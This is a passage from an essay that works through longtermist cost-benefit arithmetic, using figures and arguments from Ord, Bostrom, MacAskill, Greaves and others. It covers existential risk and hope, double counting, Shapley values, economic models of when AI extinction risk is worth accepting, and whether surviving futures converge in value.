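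A disaster during the wait could affect the author's conclusion if it stopped the good outcome from ever arriving. On the post's figures, waiting loses its advantage if the chance of such a disaster before 2100 is above about 28%. Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century, including from AI, at one in six (about 17%), so the conclusion still holds.

The commenter also argued that a universe full of paperclip-making AIs would have some value, since even a little value per AI would add up to a lot. The commenter scored a dead universe at 0, a universe of paperclip-makers at 100 to 1,100, a glorious transhumanist future at 1,000 to 1,100, and a future of astronomical suffering at −10,000. The author accepted that anyone who thinks the paperclip future is good can use the formula to justify rushing.

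This second objection is about the difference in value between success and failure, which is the same wherever zero is set. The value of a good future would also add up across the universe, so what matters is the ratio of the value of a failed AI's future to that of a good one. Given the post's probabilities and its estimate of how much value delay would lose, building early is better only if that ratio is above about 96%. The top of the commenter's range for paperclip-makers is above this threshold, but the middle is well below it.

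### Existential hope and eucatastrophe

Gains and losses can also overlap when they have separate names. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), like Greaves, define existential catastrophe by a large loss of expected value. They call its opposite an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves much more expected value than before. The chance of such an event is "existential hope", the counterpart of existential risk. They think the world has probably had at least one eucatastrophe already, the origin of life.

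Existential catastrophes and eucatastrophes are both changes in expected value, so they can be added up over a whole history without counting any loss twice. The global dictatorship lowers the future's expected value from 0.4 to 0.004 by leaving only a 1% chance of escape. If that chance later disappears, the value falls to zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count these as two existential catastrophes, since each destroys most of the expected value that was left. The losses are 0.396 and 0.004, for a total of 0.4. Counting each catastrophe as the loss of the whole future would give 0.8. If people escape instead, that is a eucatastrophe, which restores 0.396 and returns the future's expected value to 0.4.

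The lost future gets counted twice when someone measures catastrophes from the best possible outcome and eucatastrophes from the present. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, "so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe". Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, the chance of survival (S) is 0.8, and the value of surviving futures (F) is 0.1. The future is then worth 0.08 in expectation. Making the best feasible future certain would add 0.92, and failing to do so would leave the future short by the same 0.92. A funder who lists the gain under hope and the shortfall under risk gets a total of 1.84, more than the best feasible future is worth.

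Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to apply the terms "existential catastrophe" and "eucatastrophe" to events. If life fails to arise on a planet where it might have, they find it clearer to say that a eucatastrophe did not happen than that an existential catastrophe lasted billions of years.

Greaves doubts that hope and risk are usually separate targets. Suppose the future will be worth 0.5 if the world adopts a charter for governing AI and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the odds are even, the expected value is 0.275. Adoption would raise the expected value by 0.225, or 82%, and rejection would lower it by the same amount. If the threshold for a "large fraction" is 50%, rejection is an existential catastrophe and adoption is a eucatastrophe. Anyone who makes adoption more likely therefore reduces existential risk and increases existential hope at the same time.

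A project that raises the chance of adoption by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.0045. Half of that comes from a smaller chance of losing 0.225, and half from a larger chance of gaining 0.225. Counting the full 0.0045 for each doubles the project's estimated value.

Greaves gives two conditions under which the concepts diverge. The first is that the outcome is already nearly certain. If the charter has a 99% chance of being adopted, adoption would raise expected value by less than 1%, while rejection would cut it by about 90%. Rejection would then be a catastrophe, but adoption would barely improve on the status quo. At a 1% chance, adoption would multiply expected value by about nine and rejection would lower it by 8%, so only adoption would be a major event.

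The other condition is that a catastrophe or eucatastrophe must be an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, and could be a eucatastrophe. Never founding one is not an event, so someone might reasonably refuse to call it a catastrophe. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that people who try to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes are seeking to increase existential hope. Greaves finds the connection obscure, because if what comes is more danger, preparing for it reduces existential risk. That criticism seems right, and Cotton-Barratt concedes something similar in a forum post proposing existential hope as a cause. One of the post's examples is government with a longer-term focus, which may help by lowering existential risk afterwards. A funder should count that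 benefit once, whether it is classed as hope or as risk reduction. Greaves leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people could do much to bring about.

### Crediting one gain to both survival and value

With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, MacAskill calculates the value of solving each problem completely. Eliminating existential catastrophe raises the product from 0.08 to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Guaranteeing that any surviving future is as good as the best feasible one raises it from 0.08 to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. Solving both raises it to 1, a gain of 0.92.

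The separate gains add up to only 0.74. The remaining 0.18 is the interaction term, 0.2 × 0.9, which in this example is nine times the gain from solving survival alone.

People who work on one problem often assume the other is solved. A safety campaigner who expects a near-perfect future if humanity survives will say that removing a 20% risk is worth 0.20. A reformer who takes survival for granted will say that raising F from 0.1 to 1 is worth 0.90. Their claims add up to 1.10, which is more than the best feasible future is worth, because both include the 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9) that can only be gained by solving both problems.

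| How each problem is credited | Survival | Value given survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each solved alone | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Survival first, then value | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Value first, then survival | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Each as if the other were already solved | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

Either order gives the right total, because whichever problem comes second gets the whole interaction term. The split in *Beyond Existential Risk* matches the survival-first order. Averaging the two orders gives each problem half of the interaction term, so survival gets 0.11 and value gets 0.81.

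This averaging rule is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among contributors. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends it over counterfactual impact, which is the value of the world with a contributor minus its value without them. In a world where people solve both problems, the counterfactual impact of the survival work is 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 and that of the value work is 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. Both figures are correct, but they aren't shares of a total, so adding them makes no sense.

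EA Forum's *Shapley values*, a short reference entry, warns that unadjusted counterfactual estimates can cause coordination problems as well as double counting. For example, suppose one foundation can solve survival at a cost of 0.15 and another can solve value at a cost of 0.85, with costs measured by the good the money would do elsewhere. If each expects the other to go ahead, the first expects to add 0.20 and the second 0.90, so both projects look worthwhile. But together they spend 1.00 to gain 0.92. Had they used their Shapley values, 0.11 and 0.81, both would have declined because their costs were higher.

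But a Shapley value can mislead someone deciding what to do next, because that decision depends on what other people will do. If nobody is going to improve F, solving survival gains only 0.02, and a foundation that pays 0.05 for it because its average share is 0.11 overpays. If F is certain to reach 1 anyway, solving survival gains 0.20 and is worth buying even at 0.15. The averaging rule is better suited to dividing credit for joint work.

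The shares also depend on how finely someone divides the problems. Suppose F is 0.1 because institutions will capture half of the possible value and people will use space a fifth as well as they could, so that F = 0.5 × 0.2. Treating these as two separate problems alongside survival gives three contributors and six possible orders. Survival's average share then drops from 0.11 to about 0.097, even though the future is the same.

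Small projects can be overvalued in the same way. Suppose one group raises S from 0.8 to 0.81 and assumes that F is 1, while another raises F from 0.1 to 0.11 and assumes that S is 1. They claim a total gain of 0.02, but together they raise S × F by only 0.0091.

### Checking a calculation

In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, an online discussion of the curves Ord uses to represent possible futures, Ord suggests drawing a trajectory for each option and comparing those directly, instead of subtracting a default from every one. The same habit prevents most double counting:

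1. List every outcome and give each a value on one scale. Say which outcome is zero, and enter the deaths of living people only once.
2. Test the score for catastrophe with the coin flip between success and extinction. If extinction has a negative score, name the suffering or deaths that justify it.
3. For each option, multiply the values by their probabilities and add up the results. Then subtract one option's total from the other's. Don't add a separate item for "losing the future".
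4. Add 1,000 to every outcome's value and repeat the calculation. If the difference between the options changes, either the probabilities don't add up to 1 or one of the entries is a gain or loss instead of a value.
5. If several projects share the credit, calculate S × F with all of them and with none of them. Their shares must add up to the difference.

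## Measuring gains and risks in lives and money

Many people who worry about AI are not longtermists and care mainly about the eight billion people alive now, or about the citizens of one country. The two-factor split works for them too. S is still the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but F becomes the years of life, money or wellbeing that the people they care about can expect if they survive, instead of a share of the best feasible future. If F is 40 more years of life per person, cutting the risk that everyone dies now from 20% to 19% adds 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years per person, or 3.2 billion years in total.

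### The value of a statistical life

Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The value of a statistical life is what a population would pay to save one life on average by slightly reducing the risk to many people. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work.

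Forethought uses a value of $10 million to argue that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of everyone in the country dying. The United States has about 330 million people, so the sum is

330 million × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.3 trillion.

The claim is therefore correct, and even conservative. The US Department of Transportation's figures for 2021 range from about $7 million to $16.5 million per life, which would put the total between $2.3 trillion and $5.4 trillion. The method is less reliable for large risks. Each American's share of the $3.3 trillion is $10,000, which many could pay over time, but removing a 10% risk would cost $1 million each, which most people don't have.

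In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. If the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

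The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weakest number in this calculation. Shulman and Thornley support it only with their judgement that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds like ours. But the reduction is small compared with the risk of about 1.85% over the decade that they derive from Ord's estimates. The package would need to remove only about a twentieth of that risk, and it would break even with a reduction of 0.062 points.

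AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. On the same cautious assumptions, lowering the risk of a global catastrophe by one basis point is worth about $65 billion to Americans, so the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.15 basis points. Zhang's tentative price for philanthropists was $100 million per basis point of existential risk. Existential catastrophe is a narrower category, but the $65 billion is about 650 times as much, even though it excludes benefits to people in other countries and to the long-term future.

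Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should use cost-benefit arguments with governments, because the argument from future generations would justify policies that voters would not accept. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those generations never to exist, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to leave slightly risky fields, or keep colonies of people permanently underground so that they could rebuild civilisation. Cost-benefit analysis limits the sacrifices a government should demand, and Shulman and Thornley argue that following it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as following the argument from future generations.

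### Growth and extinction in one utility function

A government deciding whether to build advanced AI has to count the benefits as well as the risks. Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) puts both into one economic model. As Bostrom (2026) describes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

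A bare version of this trade-off shows why. If AI runs for T years, raises consumption at a rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk δ, the planner maximises

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u is utility, the wellbeing that people get from consumption. The expression is another product of survival and value given survival. Running the AI for longer raises the value and lowers the chance of survival. The planner should stop when

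u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A $10 million life spread over 40 remaining years comes to $250,000 a year, or about six years' consumption for someone who spends $42,000.

Suppose AI adds 10% a year to consumption and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner should then stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility (logarithmic utility), that happens after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If utility instead levels off towards a ceiling, the planner might stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. The two cases differ in θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 in the logarithmic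 case and 2 in the second. Utility has a ceiling whenever θ is above 1.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, measure social welfare as

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) × M(t) × u(C(t)) dt, with u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, M(t) is the chance that humanity survives until time t, and C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level. Utility is zero at subsistence and after extinction. The upside is faster growth. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year if people keep making the main decisions, and by perhaps 30% if AI takes them over. The downside is extinction, either at the moment of takeover or later. Growiec and Prettner allow for late extinction because an AI might start with good goals and then fail to correct them as circumstances change. They say that Jones treats the danger as a one-off.

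If the only danger is immediate extinction with probability p, building AI is worth (1 − p) × W_A, where W_A is welfare with a perfectly safe AI. The planner should build it only if

p < 1 − W₀ / W_A

where W₀ is welfare without it. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the limit is 45% when θ is 1. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, with θ at 1.5, it is 0.28%. (One sentence in their paper has 0.0028%, but their table and discussion agree on 0.28%.) If extinction is certain to follow eventually, the planner in this case should build AI only if the end comes at least 196 years after takeover.

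The very low limits for θ above 1 depend on where the model sets zero. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. On that scale, with θ at 1.5, they already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility. Unlimited wealth could add less than half a percent, so almost no risk is worth taking for it. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, far more than the six years implied by a $10 million life. If we raise the subsistence level until a year of life is worth six years' consumption, and change nothing else, the planner accepts much more risk:

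| θ | Highest acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

A higher θ still makes the planner more cautious. But if people value their lives at the prices their other choices imply, AI doesn't have to be almost perfectly safe to be worth building.

In a later paper (2025), Jones studied how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk. Growiec and Prettner calculate the most that would be worth paying. With θ at 1, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever. The economy in this calculation grows by 30% a year, so the eighth that remains is as large as the whole economy was about seven years earlier. People who paid this price would reach each level of consumption about seven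 years later than people who didn't, although the first few years would be very hard.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their figures measure how much complete safety would be worth, not whether research could provide it. But spending is so far below these amounts that their conclusion holds unless extra research would achieve almost nothing.

### Why longer lives justify more risk than extra consumption

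Extinction takes away years of life, and extra consumption is a poor substitute for those years once people are fairly rich. Suppose people have 40 years left and already get 90% of the highest possible utility each year, for a total of 36 units. Unlimited wealth would raise the total to 40, which justifies a risk of at most 1 − 36/40 = 10%. Doubling their remaining lifespan at today's level of consumption would raise the total from 36 to 72, which justifies a risk of up to 50%.

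Robert Hall and Jones used the same idea in 2007 to explain why richer societies spend a larger share of their income on health. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less, but another year of life is still worth having. According to Bostrom's summary, the acceptable risk in Jones's 2024 paper is much higher if AI lowers death rates as well as speeding up growth.

### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

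In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers people already alive and gives no weight to whether future generations exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might let medicine hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

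(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below 97%. In terms of the split, never launching gives S = 1 and F = 40 years. Launching at a 10% risk lowers S to 0.9 and raises F to 1,400 years. The existential impact is −0.1 × 40 = −4 years per person, and the trajectory impact is 0.9 × 1,360 = 1,224 years. The loss is small because extinction takes only the 40 years that people would have had anyway.

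The limit depends on how much longer people would live and on whether they discount distant years. The table gives it for several cases, using Bostrom's formulas:

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400 | 97% |
| Life expectancy rises from 40 years to 60 | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with a 3% yearly discount | 44% |
| 1,400 years, with a 3% yearly discount and life twice as good | 72% |

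Discounting makes such a difference because at 3% a year, even an endless life is worth only 33 undiscounted years.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk is now 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay without discounting is only about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving development into secret military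 programmes.

### Objections to counting only life-years

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that, besides years of healthy life, living people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that a wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis. Leaving out that wish is a large omission, because the calculation is supposed to cover the interests of people alive now. A parent who would give up a chance of 1,400 years of life to protect their family line loses something in an extinction that Bostrom's calculation doesn't count.

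Another commenter thought the ethical premise made the conclusion inevitable, and that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. This is somewhat overstated, because the basic model requires at least a 3% chance of success, which no earlier generation had. But it is hard to accept that a 3% chance would have justified the gamble. Bostrom said he did not endorse the view as a complete ethics and was working out what one part of a more plausible view implies. A defender of the premise cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly did not rate extinction as uniquely bad.

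Some readers pointed out that death isn't the worst outcome. An AI loyal to a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose one failure in ten gave people 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a success would be good. The average failure would then be worth −140 years instead of zero, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 88%. If every failure were like this, the limit would be 49%.

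Others suggested longevity research or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as safer routes to a long life. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make it better to wait longer for superintelligence. This objection may matter most in practice, because it gives people who accept his ethics a reason to fund ageing research before taking a large risk with AI.

### Keeping present deaths and lost future lives apart

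These results are in dollars, discounted utility or years of life, so they cannot simply be added to basis points of future value. Converting them requires a judgement about how much the long-term future matters compared with people alive today. Measuring in money adds another problem, because poorer people can pay less to avoid the same risk.

Some of the results also overlap with S × F, which covers everything after 2100. If people alive now live for 1,400 years on average, about 95% of those years fall after 2100. Growiec and Prettner's measure of welfare has no end date. With constant utility, 11% of it comes after 2100 at a 3% discount rate, and 86% at 0.2%, the lowest rate they use. Adding either total to S × F would count the years after 2100 twice.

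Forethought's derivation avoids this if its term for the near future counts only what happens before 2100. An analyst could also divide by person, putting the whole lives of people alive today in one term and everyone else's in the other. Either method works if both terms use the same dividing line.

Suppose S is 0.8, F is 0.1, and the eight billion people alive each have 40 years left, all before 2100. A safety project that cuts the risk of imminent extinction by one basis point saves 32 million years of life before 2100 and adds 0.1 basis points of the best feasible future. A constitutional reform that raises F by one basis point saves no lives now but adds 0.8 basis points of the best feasible future. The reform is better only if the extra 0.7 basis points are worth more than 32 million years of life, which means valuing the best feasible future at more than about 457 billion years of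 life today, or 1.4 times all the years that people now alive have left. A longtermist would value that future far more than this and choose the reform, while someone who counts only people alive now would choose the safety project.

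## How much value surviving futures are likely to reach

Most examples so far have set F, the value of surviving futures, at 0.1. The figure comes from MacAskill, who gives a survival probability above 80% and a value given survival below 10% as illustrations close to his own views. If he is right, a civilisation that avoids every catastrophe can still expect to miss nine tenths of the value it could achieve. If F is instead 0.9, survival is most of the task, as Bostrom thought. Nobody can observe F, so any figure for it depends on arguments about what future people will want, what they will be able to do and what is worth having.

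### Dichotomy

If true, Dichotomy would make survival nearly all that matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines it in terms of the difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy holds that this difference falls into two clusters across possible futures, one near zero and the other at some high positive value, with few futures in between, and that nothing people do can move the future outside the clusters.

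Maxipok follows if people can also change the chance of ending up in the low cluster, and if moving a future within a cluster matters much less than moving it from one cluster to the other. The paper accepts both conditions. Suppose surviving futures are all worth between 0.96 and 1, with an average of 0.98, and the chance of survival (S) is 0.8. Eliminating catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196. Making every surviving future perfect would add only 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, about a twelfth as much.

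The high cluster need not be good in any ordinary sense. If competition pushed every surviving civilisation into the same mediocre form, Dichotomy would still be true, and F would be close to 1 because even the best feasible future would be mediocre.

### Whether good-enough societies converge

Bostrom supported the two-cluster picture by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%.

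The paper replies with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Evolutionary pressure wouldn't decide the outcome, because a world dictator has no rivals. Even without a dictator, people who understood such pressures could work together to resist them.

Greater wealth might lead people to converge on doing good even if greater wisdom doesn't. Suppose a person's utility from spending x dollars on themselves and y dollars on doing good is ln(x) + y/10,000,000. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds about 1/x to their utility, which is more than a dollar spent on doing good adds until x reaches $10 million. They would therefore give away nothing if they had $1 million, but 99.9% of their money if they had $10 billion. If future people are rich enough, they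 could spend most of their resources on doing good even if they only weakly want to.

Some selfish wishes don't fade with wealth. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest, their combined demand has no limit. Others might care about something beyond themselves but be wrong about what is good, and fill space with temples to their god. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds some evidence from today's billionaires, whose $16 trillion would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence about people who might be millions of times richer.

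People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought points out that these things are useful for almost any goal, so this agreement reveals little about people's final goals. People with different final goals may want similar things now but very different things once advanced technology gives them more options. For example, a life designed for pleasure might then have almost nothing in common with a life designed to satisfy preferences.

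Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide to the future. Some of it came from outside pressure, as when the US government pushed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Much of the rest came from people who campaigned for their own rights. Chickens can't campaign for theirs, and developers could design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct the mistakes of fact and logic that cause many moral disagreements, and could help people reflect for far longer than anyone can now. But people may choose advisers who share their outlook, much as politicians do, or ignore advice that seems alien to them.

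Forethought argues that the prospects are doubtful whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, careful reasoners might find them, but the truths could be strange and demanding, and people might not want to act on them. If they don't, each person's ideal depends on their own starting point and way of reflecting. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree on which physical systems produce it most efficiently and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best.

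Forethought considers it unlikely that most people will converge on the right view and act on it, because some people care only about a particular cause, and sharing facts may not settle which experiences are better. People who sincerely want to do what is best, and are unsure what that is, seem more likely to move closer together by learning from each other.

### Whether value has a low upper limit

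Surviving civilisations could also end up close in value without agreeing on anything, if there is a low limit on how valuable the future can be. The paper's example is bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling:

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where wᵢ is the wellbeing of person i. If f(w) = 1 − e^(−w), a society with a total wellbeing of 3 has a value of 0.95, and one ten times as large has a value of almost exactly 1.

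The idea of a ceiling has intuitive support. Few people would give up "Common-sense utopia", the paper's free, happy society of a hundred billion people, for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A ceiling would also explain why it seems wrong to sacrifice a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

To support Dichotomy, though, the ceiling has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving futures to get near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe also makes the best choice today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have lived. If there are many alien civilisations, humanity can add only a little to the total. Over that small range the curve is almost a straight line, so ten times as much good is worth about ten times as much. The hundred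 billion happy people would then be worth very little compared with a civilisation that used all the resources within reach.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore consider a ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, and find that the result depends on how the theory combines goods and bads. Suppose one star system of utopia is worth 0.5, halfway to the ceiling, and one of misery is worth −0.5. If the theory counts good and bad separately, a civilisation with 10²² star systems of happy people and one of misery is worth about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the single bad system halves the civilisation's value.

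If the theory subtracts bad from good before applying the ceiling, that single system hardly matters. But such a theory has the odd consequence that a million galaxies of misery, balanced exactly by happiness elsewhere, would be worth zero, and adding one star system of utopia would raise the value to 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that this is the only kind of bounded view that makes a great future easy to reach, and that it isn't very plausible. As discussed earlier, bounded views also imply that survival could have negative expected value if badness has no matching limit.

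Vast numbers of people may be unlikely to live in misery, since people who could end their lives wouldn't continue ones they found worse than death. That would weaken the objections based on misery, but the reasoning doesn't apply to animals or digital minds whose owners don't give them that choice.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of MacAskill's work with Christian Tarsney, presents a newer theory that limits value differently, in which each additional life or experience adds less value when many similar ones already exist. Total value has an upper limit, but approaching it requires great variety. In a follow-up post also called *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says this would make the best futures a very narrow target. For example, if human-like experiences made up 5% of the possible kinds of good experience, a universe full of joyful and varied human-like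 lives could reach at most about 5% of the maximum. So F can be low even if total value has an upper limit.

### Whether only the best uses of resources count

The third defence of Dichotomy is that all other uses of matter and energy may be worth almost nothing compared with the best one. This defence doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that produces as much pleasure as possible per joule. The paper's test is whether other likely uses with positive value are, on average, less than a thousandth as good as the best ones.

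It rejects the quick argument that this claim follows because almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Future people won't choose among those arrangements at random. General Motors reliably makes working cars, even though almost no arrangement of metal is one. The relevant comparison is with the uses of matter that future people are likely to choose.

The evidence is mixed on whether some experiences are far more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works similarly.

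Another test is to imagine choosing between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten years of no value otherwise. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may not be able to imagine what other kinds of mind could feel, and the paper doesn't take a position.

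MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for a low F needs a much weaker claim than Dichotomy. If typical uses of resources are a tenth as good as the best, and people rarely choose the best, F is about 0.1 and Dichotomy is false. Typical uses would count as near zero only if they were at most roughly a thousandth as good as the best.

Even if the best uses are that much better, Maxipok's recommendations would differ from what people expect, because persuading future people to make valorium would count as reducing existential risk, just as preventing an AI takeover does. Suppose 80% of futures avoid both extinction and AI takeover, but only a tenth of those produce valorium. If the other nine-tenths are worth less than 0.001, they fail Forethought's strict test for survival, so S is 0.08 and F is close to 1.

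### Dividing resources among many groups

All three defences become weaker if different groups control different parts of space. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats this as one of its two general objections to Dichotomy. If valorium is all that matters, the future's value is roughly proportional to the share of resources its makers control, so it is worth about 0.1 if they control 10% and about 0.6 if they control 60%. Individuals might also divide their resources between selfish and moral uses, which would make intermediate values still more likely.

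A critic could reply that dividing resources finely enough makes futures more alike. Suppose each group independently has a 10% chance of producing valorium. With one group, the future is worth either 0 or 1. With 100 equal groups, about two thirds of futures are worth between 0.07 and 0.13, and with 10,000 groups that range narrows to between 0.097 and 0.103. The future at the 99.99th percentile would then be worth about 0.11 on this scale, so F would be about 0.9 and survival would again be most of what matters.

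The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the groups choose independently. Groups that settle space after a shared history, with similar laws and AI advisers, might make the same mistakes. Even a predictable total isn't necessarily hard to change. If better moral education before settlement raised every group's chance from 10% to 11%, the total would almost certainly rise to about 0.11, increasing the value of surviving futures by a tenth without changing the chance of survival.

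### What trade between moral views could achieve

People who disagree about what is good might still be able to trade so that each gets most of what they want. Suppose one group wants a pleasant, free society in the Milky Way and another wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could have this galaxy and the second all the others, and both would get close to their ideal future. Forethought thinks this kind of trade is the most likely route to a "mostly great" future, one worth at least half as much as the best feasible one. This route would require only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, to hold the right moral view and act on it.

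Trade helps much less when both sides want as many resources as possible for different things. They could look for a hybrid that satisfies both, such as minds that are both blissful and wise. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that even a perfect hybrid would only double what each of two equal partners could achieve alone. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred partners and a single hybrid nearly ideal for all of them.

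The gains can be much larger if people share a goal that each cares about only a little. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy filled with simulations of themselves at 1,000 and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 1, whoever owns it. Each gets 1,000 if they all act separately, but 1,000,000 if they all use their galaxies for the shared goal.

Such a deal is hard to enforce. Someone who lets the others contribute but keeps their own galaxy for simulations gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, slightly more than they would get by cooperating. The deal also requires power to be widely spread, because it benefits the participants only if there are more than a thousand of them. Forethought therefore favours a broad distribution of power together with a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. This might not work if people spend a fixed share of their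 income on shared goods whatever the price. Cooperation would also produce nothing of value if the shared goal turned out to be worthless.

Threats are the other danger. If one person cares about animals, another could threaten to torture animals unless they hand over some of their resources. Forethought thinks that even a small number of threats carried out could destroy most of the future's value on many moral views:

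| What the correct moral view is like | Mostly great future through trade if people carry out some threats | Mostly great future through trade if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, bad subtracted from good and not weighted heavily | Likely | Within reach |
| Low ceiling, bad subtracted from good and weighted heavily | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Low ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Within reach |
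| No ceiling | Uncertain or unlikely | Unlikely |

Even without threats, trade can help only if supporters of the right view have some power. If one person or a small group controls the world, those supporters may have nothing to trade.

### Uncertainty about moral theories

The second general objection to Dichotomy is that nobody knows which of these theories is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that surviving futures are all worth 1, and a 50% chance that their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This person should think there is a 45% chance that a surviving future is worth between 0.05 and 0.95, which is in the gap between the clusters.

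*Beyond Existential Risk* admits that this argument is too simple. If much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true, the theories that support it could dominate the average even if they are unlikely. But someone who gives extra weight to a theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than the alternatives must also consider theories on which it is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. If the stakes rise faster than the person's confidence falls, the least likely theories dominate and the average grows without limit.

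The same difficulty affects F directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who gives equal credence to three moral views. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the view without a ceiling and 0.8 on each of the other two. If all three views treat the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important, the average is

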